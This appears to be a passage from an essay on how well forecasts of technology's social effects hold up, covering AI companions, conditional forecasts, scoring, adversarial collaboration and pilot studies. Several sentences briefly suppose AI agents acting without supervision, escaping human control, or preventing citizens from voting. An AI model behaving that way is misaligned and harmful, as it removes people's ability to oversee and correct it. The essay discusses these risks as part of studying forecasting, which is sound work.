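| Hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Use | Too low; Kokotajlo now says billions |
| AI propaganda would increase enormously | Social effect | Apparently much less than expected |
| Political groups would move to separate versions of the internet | Social effect | Largely wrong |

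The claims about social effects did worse than the technical ones, as Wise's finding would suggest. Kokotajlo attributes this to having extended the politics of 2021 into the future. At the time, many technology companies seemed left-wing and willing to police speech, so he expected them to use AI to police speech and their opponents to build rival platforms. Instead, many companies became less interested in policing speech, and some changed political sides. Knowing more about language models would not have helped him foresee these changes.

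Six selected claims are weak evidence, though, and people can grade the same claim differently. The essay predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among the most impressive successes, while Collier points out that companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo also thinks the effect of propaganda could be as large as he feared without anyone noticing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. If the effect really was small, the feared harm came closer to fading to zero than to reversing.

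A longer but less relevant record shows the same pattern. The investors behind the annual State of AI Report grade their own forecasts, and *Predictions* gives them 57% on 69 forecasts, counting partial successes as half. They did better at forecasting the technology and the companies building it than at forecasting what dealmakers and governments would do. Few people would call a merger a social effect, but government decisions help determine how a technology affects people.

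### Are past technologies a guide to AI?

One reason to doubt that the evidence from television and the internet has much bearing on AI is speed. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, which would shorten the delay further.

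AI may also act on its own. A television set shows whatever a station sends it, so critics could predict its effects by studying broadcasters and viewers. Predicting the effects of an AI agent that pursues a goal for days without supervision also requires predicting what the agent will do. Some of the harm might also be permanent. Congress could fund better television programmes in 1967, after years of complaints about the old ones, but people might be unable to correct the harm done by AI that had escaped their control.

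Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, by contrast, expect the speed of AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. ChatGPT's 100 million early users are not strong evidence against this, because a lawyer can try a chatbot in five minutes, but her firm may need years to decide who checks its work, what to charge for it and how to train junior staff.

The disagreement is partly about which history to use. Kokotajlo points out that economic growth was once far slower, so an economist who relied on precedent two hundred years ago would have ruled out the growth that followed. Collier replies that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

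Forecasts that extend a trend of acceleration can also go wrong. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recall that the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction as a model for all technology. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on such views of history than on technical facts. They therefore want more kinds of people to count as experts. An engineer may know best how a model works, but has no special authority on whether the spread of electricity is a good comparison for AI.

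The earlier cases remain a useful guide to AI's everyday effects, whichever side is right about the pace. As before, the first users may be unusual, early studies may be small, and companies will redesign their products. Faster progress would make some of these problems worse, because a study could be out of date before publication. For example, AI's effect on experienced programmers' speed probably changed sign within about a year. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, researchers will have more time to notice such changes. The earlier cases are a much poorer guide to what AI might do without human direction, since neither television nor social media had goals of its own.

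### Why forecasts of catastrophe are different

Warnings of an AI catastrophe can go wrong in different ways from forecasts about loneliness or learning, so this evidence doesn't show that they are as likely to reverse.

The net effect of a chatbot on loneliness may be close to zero, so a little new evidence can change the sign of the estimate. Forecasts of catastrophe are different, because new evidence can change how likely a catastrophe seems but not whether it would be harmful. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population. If experts lower their estimate of that risk from 5% to 0.1%, they are predicting almost no risk, but they aren't predicting a benefit.

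AI's net effect on the total risk of catastrophe *could* change sign. Suppose AI adds two percentage points of risk by making dangerous weapons easier to build, but removes three by helping doctors stop pandemics. The total risk then falls by one point, but a small revision to either number could reverse that. The institute asked separately about a catastrophe from any cause and one that AI directly causes.

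A general question about AI's impact can also hide a serious risk. Suppose an expert sees a 90% chance that AI will make society better off by 10 points and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −200. The expected effect is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11

An expert could honestly tell a survey that AI's impact will probably be positive while believing that its expected effect is very bad. In Pew Research Center's survey, 20% of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, but only 15% expected its overall impact to be negative.

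Forecasts of catastrophe may be no more accurate than forecasts of everyday effects. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting such catastrophes, so estimates could be far too high or far too low. Experts' mistakes about television or Facebook are only weak evidence of which way the estimates are wrong. Those mistakes mostly came from misjudging what people would do with a product, while the risk of losing control of AI depends largely on how AI systems behave and whether safeguards work.

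## How should forecasts be made and used when the sign may change?

"Will AI companions be good for people?" is too vague to have one answer. Early trials found that talking to a chatbot temporarily relieves loneliness, but they did not establish the long-term effect, which may differ between a widower who chats for 20 minutes a day and a teenager who chats for three hours. Forecasters would do better to split the question into narrower ones that a trial could check.

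### One question rewritten as four

Each forecast below compares people who have a companion app with similar people who don't. An effect counts as negligible if it is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Group | Product design and daily limit | Adoption | Outcome after a year's use, by December 2028 | Benefit | Negligible | Harm |
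|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 70 who live alone | Suggests phoning friends and family; 30 minutes | 5% of the group | Loneliness | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ages 16 and 17 | Urges users to keep chatting; no limit | 10% of classmates | Time with friends in person | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Ages 16 and 17 | Urges users to keep chatting; no limit | 60% of classmates | Time with friends in person | 5% | 30% | 65% |
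| Ages 16 and 17 | Suggests messaging a friend; 30 minutes | 60% of classmates | Time with friends in person | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The second and third forecasts differ only in adoption. This forecaster thinks a teenager is more likely to lose touch with friends if the friends are also at home talking to chatbots. The fourth suggests that a different design and a time limit could remove much of the danger.

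The table gives a limit on use rather than the time people choose to spend. Researchers can assign limits at random, which avoids the problem with comparing heavy and light users.

Asking forecasters for separate probabilities of benefit, harm and a negligible effect reveals differences that a vote would hide. Someone who answers 45% benefit, 10% negligible and 45% harm expects a real effect but can't tell its sign. Someone who answers 5% benefit, 90% negligible and 5% harm expects hardly any effect. Both might be recorded as undecided if they were asked only whether companions would do more good than harm.

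### Choosing the conditions

All four forecasts are conditional, so nobody can score them unless their conditions come true. Laws can change those conditions. In June 2026, UK ministers also announced a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots (UK Government, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*). If the rule works, an earlier forecast about how such chatbots would affect British 16-year-olds will be void rather than wrong, because its condition won't have been met.

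Conditional forecasts let decision-makers compare the outcomes expected with and without a policy. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because most don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. But the comparison can mislead if governments mostly impose time limits where AI companions are already doing harm, because bad outcomes will then be more common where limits apply, even if the limits don't cause them. Question writers should therefore ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides where the limit applies.

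If forecasters allowed three possibilities for each of the six features in the table, they would face 3⁶ = 729 combinations. They need a way to choose the conditions that matter most, and one is to ask how far each answer would change their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that companions will make teenagers lonelier in the long run. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a trial will soon find users seeing less of their friends, which would raise her estimate to 60%. Otherwise she would lower it to 20%. On average, the trial would move her estimate by

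0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 percentage points

A scandal that would raise her estimate to 90% but has a 1% chance of happening would move the estimate by only about 1.2 points on average, so she should spend her time on the trial.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate measure of this kind in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, what would change their minds about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Among the compared questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

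This is encouraging, but eight people is a tiny sample, and the writers of the popular questions weren't trying to make them informative in this way. The measure also relies on forecasters' guesses about how they would change their minds. Even the best question scored about 6% of the maximum.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

People who have already taken sides can explain away almost any result, so it helps if they agree beforehand on what would count as bad news and what they would do about it. That definition has to be precise. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, ask about AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

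A regulator might announce that it will require a 30-minute default limit on AI companions if teenagers with access spend at least 10% less time with friends than a randomly chosen comparison group. It could also say what evidence would lead it to lift the limit, since the early fears may be wrong too.

A regulator that watches many signs will get false alarms. If it watches 20 and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

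1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Acting only when two independent surveys show the same sign lowers the chance to about 5%, but it also delays the response to real harm.

### Panels with a record

A panel that answers the same questions every year can show how expert opinion is changing, as long as the organisers keep most of the same members and report newcomers' answers separately. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends Delphi surveys for regular updates because they are quick and fairly cheap. It also warns that the surveys' emphasis on consensus may suppress valuable information. Organisers can reduce that risk by publishing the full range of answers as well as the median.

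They should also score old answers. A common method, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened:

score = (p_benefit − o_benefit)² + (p_negligible − o_negligible)² + (p_harm − o_harm)²

Each *p* is a forecast probability. The *o* for the result that occurred is 1, and the other two are 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a trial finds that the product in the table's third forecast did harm. A forecaster who gave 5%, 30% and 65% scores about 0.22, while one who gave 80%, 10% and 10% scores 1.46. A good score on one question could be luck, so the panel needs many questions to identify the good forecasters.

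The results used to score forecasts are themselves estimates. If a small trial's data are compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm, the organisers should leave the question open instead of recording a negligible effect. They should also name the trial or method in advance, or the forecasters will argue about which study counts.

### Studies designed by opponents

Researchers who disagree can run a study together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called an adversarial collaboration. The guide *Adversarial collaboration* describes a procedure he helped develop, in which two opponents and a neutral arbiter agree on an experiment. Each opponent states beforehand what result they expect and what would change their mind. Either opponent can propose a follow-up, and all three work on the final paper.

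Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theories, though many came to understand when each side's theory held. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey missed anyone who had quit in frustration.

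Argument alone seems to change forecasts less. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel on AI, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants expected one of the best warning signs they could find for 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A disagreement about AI companions should be easier to settle, because a trial can measure loneliness within a year.

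The dispute over social media shows why opponents first need to agree on the question. Haidt and Zach Rausch argue in the World Happiness Report (2026) that social media is harming young people on a scale large enough to affect whole populations. The next chapter, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026), points out that scientific organisations have reached different conclusions about it. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* separates two questions that the sides often confuse: whether social media measurably changes the average teenager's mental health, and whether it is safe. A product that seriously injures one child in 10,000 could have almost no effect on the average and still be unsafe.

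A joint study of AI companions could therefore measure both average loneliness and the number of people who come to serious harm. Each side might be right about the outcome it predicted.

### Keeping a comparison group

Once nearly everyone has a product, researchers have few people left to compare its users with. A company or government can avoid this by releasing the product to randomly chosen towns or schools first and to the others a year later. If whole schools get it together, researchers can also detect effects on pupils who don't use it.

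The comparison group may get the product another way, as HomeNet's did. A company could hardly keep teenagers in half the country away from every AI companion, but it could release one feature, such as memory of past conversations, to some schools before others.

Facebook has kept a comparison group of this sort since 2013, showing no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. The experiment shows that a company can hold back part of a product for a long time. But the friends of users without ads still saw them, so the experiment can't show what Facebook would be like if nobody saw ads.

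Researchers can also find a comparison group for a new restriction if they start before it applies to everyone. According to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*, researchers planned to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, for autumn 2026. A randomly chosen group would use an app that limits their time on social media for six weeks, while the others would have no limit. Born in Bradford, the research programme running the trial, expected to finish collecting data before Christmas. Britain's ban on social media for under-16s is due in spring 2027, after which the country will have no unrestricted group of the same age.

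After that, researchers will need other comparisons. Sebastian reports in *We must study how the social media ban impacts youth mental health* that ten research teams are preparing to study the ban. Some will compare children before and after it, others those just under and just over 16, and one team will use countries without similar restrictions. None of these is as good as introducing the ban in randomly chosen areas first, but a staggered ban might be hard to defend politically, since teenagers are more willing to accept limits that apply to everyone.

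### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, changing it has become expensive and difficult. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause. By the time people understood the pollution, they had built cities and jobs around cars.

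Better forecasts can ease the dilemma a little, but Collingridge did not think they would resolve it. A decision-maker can instead try to keep the technology easy to change while learning about it, for example by signing short contracts or requiring companies to build in a time limit that a regulator can adjust.

Governments can sometimes overcome this dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines how well they have controlled such risks since the 1970s. They have often succeeded when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, countries were able to clean up car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, because engineers could measure the exhaust and knew how to reduce it. Control has been harder when the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, which is the main uncertainty about AI companions. Acting late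 also works only if the damage is reversible.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a government is considering giving AI companions to lonely pensioners. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan would do good worth 10 points and a 40% chance that it would do equally large harm. If it adopts the plan at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2

A pilot that costs 1 point and reliably reveals the sign lets the government adopt the plan only if it works:

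0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = +5

The pilot is worth running even though the plan already looks better than doing nothing. If running the pilot would lose more than 4 points, the government would do better to adopt the plan at once.

Real pilots make mistakes. If this one gets the sign right with probability *a*, whichever sign is true, and the government follows the result, the expected value is

0.6 × a × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − a) × 10 − 1 = 10a − 5

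This exceeds 2 only if *a* is above 70%. If the pilot is no better than a coin toss, the government should ignore it and will have wasted 1 point.

A British pilot of social media restrictions could not show how a teenager would fare if everyone left together, because the teenagers' friends kept their accounts. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes 309 interviews with teenagers and their parents before a month in which some families removed social media apps, limited them to 15 minutes a day or imposed a night-time curfew. Researchers also assigned families partly by preference, and some families then switched to a different restriction.

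Savanta said the pilot study could not establish cause. The government announced its ban on 15 June, while Savanta was still interviewing families, and said in July that the results supported the ban, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026). Participants reported sleeping better, but they might have said so even if a national ban would not improve mental health. The pilot was more useful for choosing between restrictions, since families found the curfew the easiest to enforce.

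Delay can also make a good pilot a bad choice. If waiting for the result loses a share *d* of the pensioners' benefit, a perfectly accurate pilot is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − d) − 1 = 5 − 6d

It loses to immediate adoption once *d* exceeds one half. A three-year trial of a product that will be obsolete in four years would lose about three-quarters of the benefit and be worth only 0.5. (The Bradford trial lasts six weeks, which keeps the delay short but could miss effects that take a year to appear.)

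Finally, a pilot protects people only if its harm stops when it does. Suppose that, in the harmful case, pensioners lose friends during the trial and never get them back, at a cost of 8 points. The pilot is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 − 1 = +1.8

which is slightly worse than adopting at once. If the possible harm were 50 points and the pilot could cause all of it, adopting at once would be worth −14 and the pilot −15. The government should do neither until someone finds a safer test.

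For the same reason, people can reasonably want different amounts of proof. If an action gains G when it works and loses L when it doesn't, it is worth taking without a pilot when its chance of working exceeds L ÷ (G + L). This threshold is 50% if G and L are both 10, but only about 17% if G is 10 and L is 2. A parent who tries a month without TikTok can easily change course, so weak evidence may be enough. A government that bans it for millions of children needs stronger evidence, unless it has made the ban easy to undo.

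### Would this much care lead to paralysis?

People who like things as they are can always demand another study. A company already selling its product gains from every year a regulator waits for evidence. Sebastian accepts that politicians will sometimes have to act before the evidence is complete.

But the calculation that favours a first pilot often counts against a second. Suppose the pensioners' pilot is 90% accurate and finds a benefit. The chance that the plan really works rises from 60% to

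(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

Even a perfect second pilot would prevent a 10-point harm only 7% of the time, so it would be worth about 0.7 points. If running it also loses 1 point, the government should go ahead without it.

The government can also set a deadline and announce in advance what it will do if the evidence hasn't arrived by then, so that neither side gains by delaying. It should still measure people's mental health before it acts, because it can't take that measurement afterwards.

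### Are conditional forecasts too complicated to use?

A good set of forecasts can take a lot of work, as McCaslin and colleagues concede of their 24 interviews and 75 questions. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview or getting help from language models. Each narrow forecast also has less evidence behind it. For example, nobody may have studied 16-year-olds who use a particular design for 30 minutes a day, in which case the probabilities should be close to those for similar groups.

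The finished forecasts are easier to read than to make. The forecasting website Metaculus opened a short version of the AI risk questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), with one main question, four warning signs and a pair of conditional forecasts for each sign. Most people need even fewer forecasts. A charity deciding whether to offer companions to old people who live alone needs only the first forecast in the table, and a head teacher needs only those about teenagers. If most pupils will have the app, the forecast chance of harm is 65% when it urges them to keep chatting without limit, but 20% when it suggests messaging a friend and stops after 30 minutes. The head teacher can therefore ask the company for both the suggestion and the time limit.
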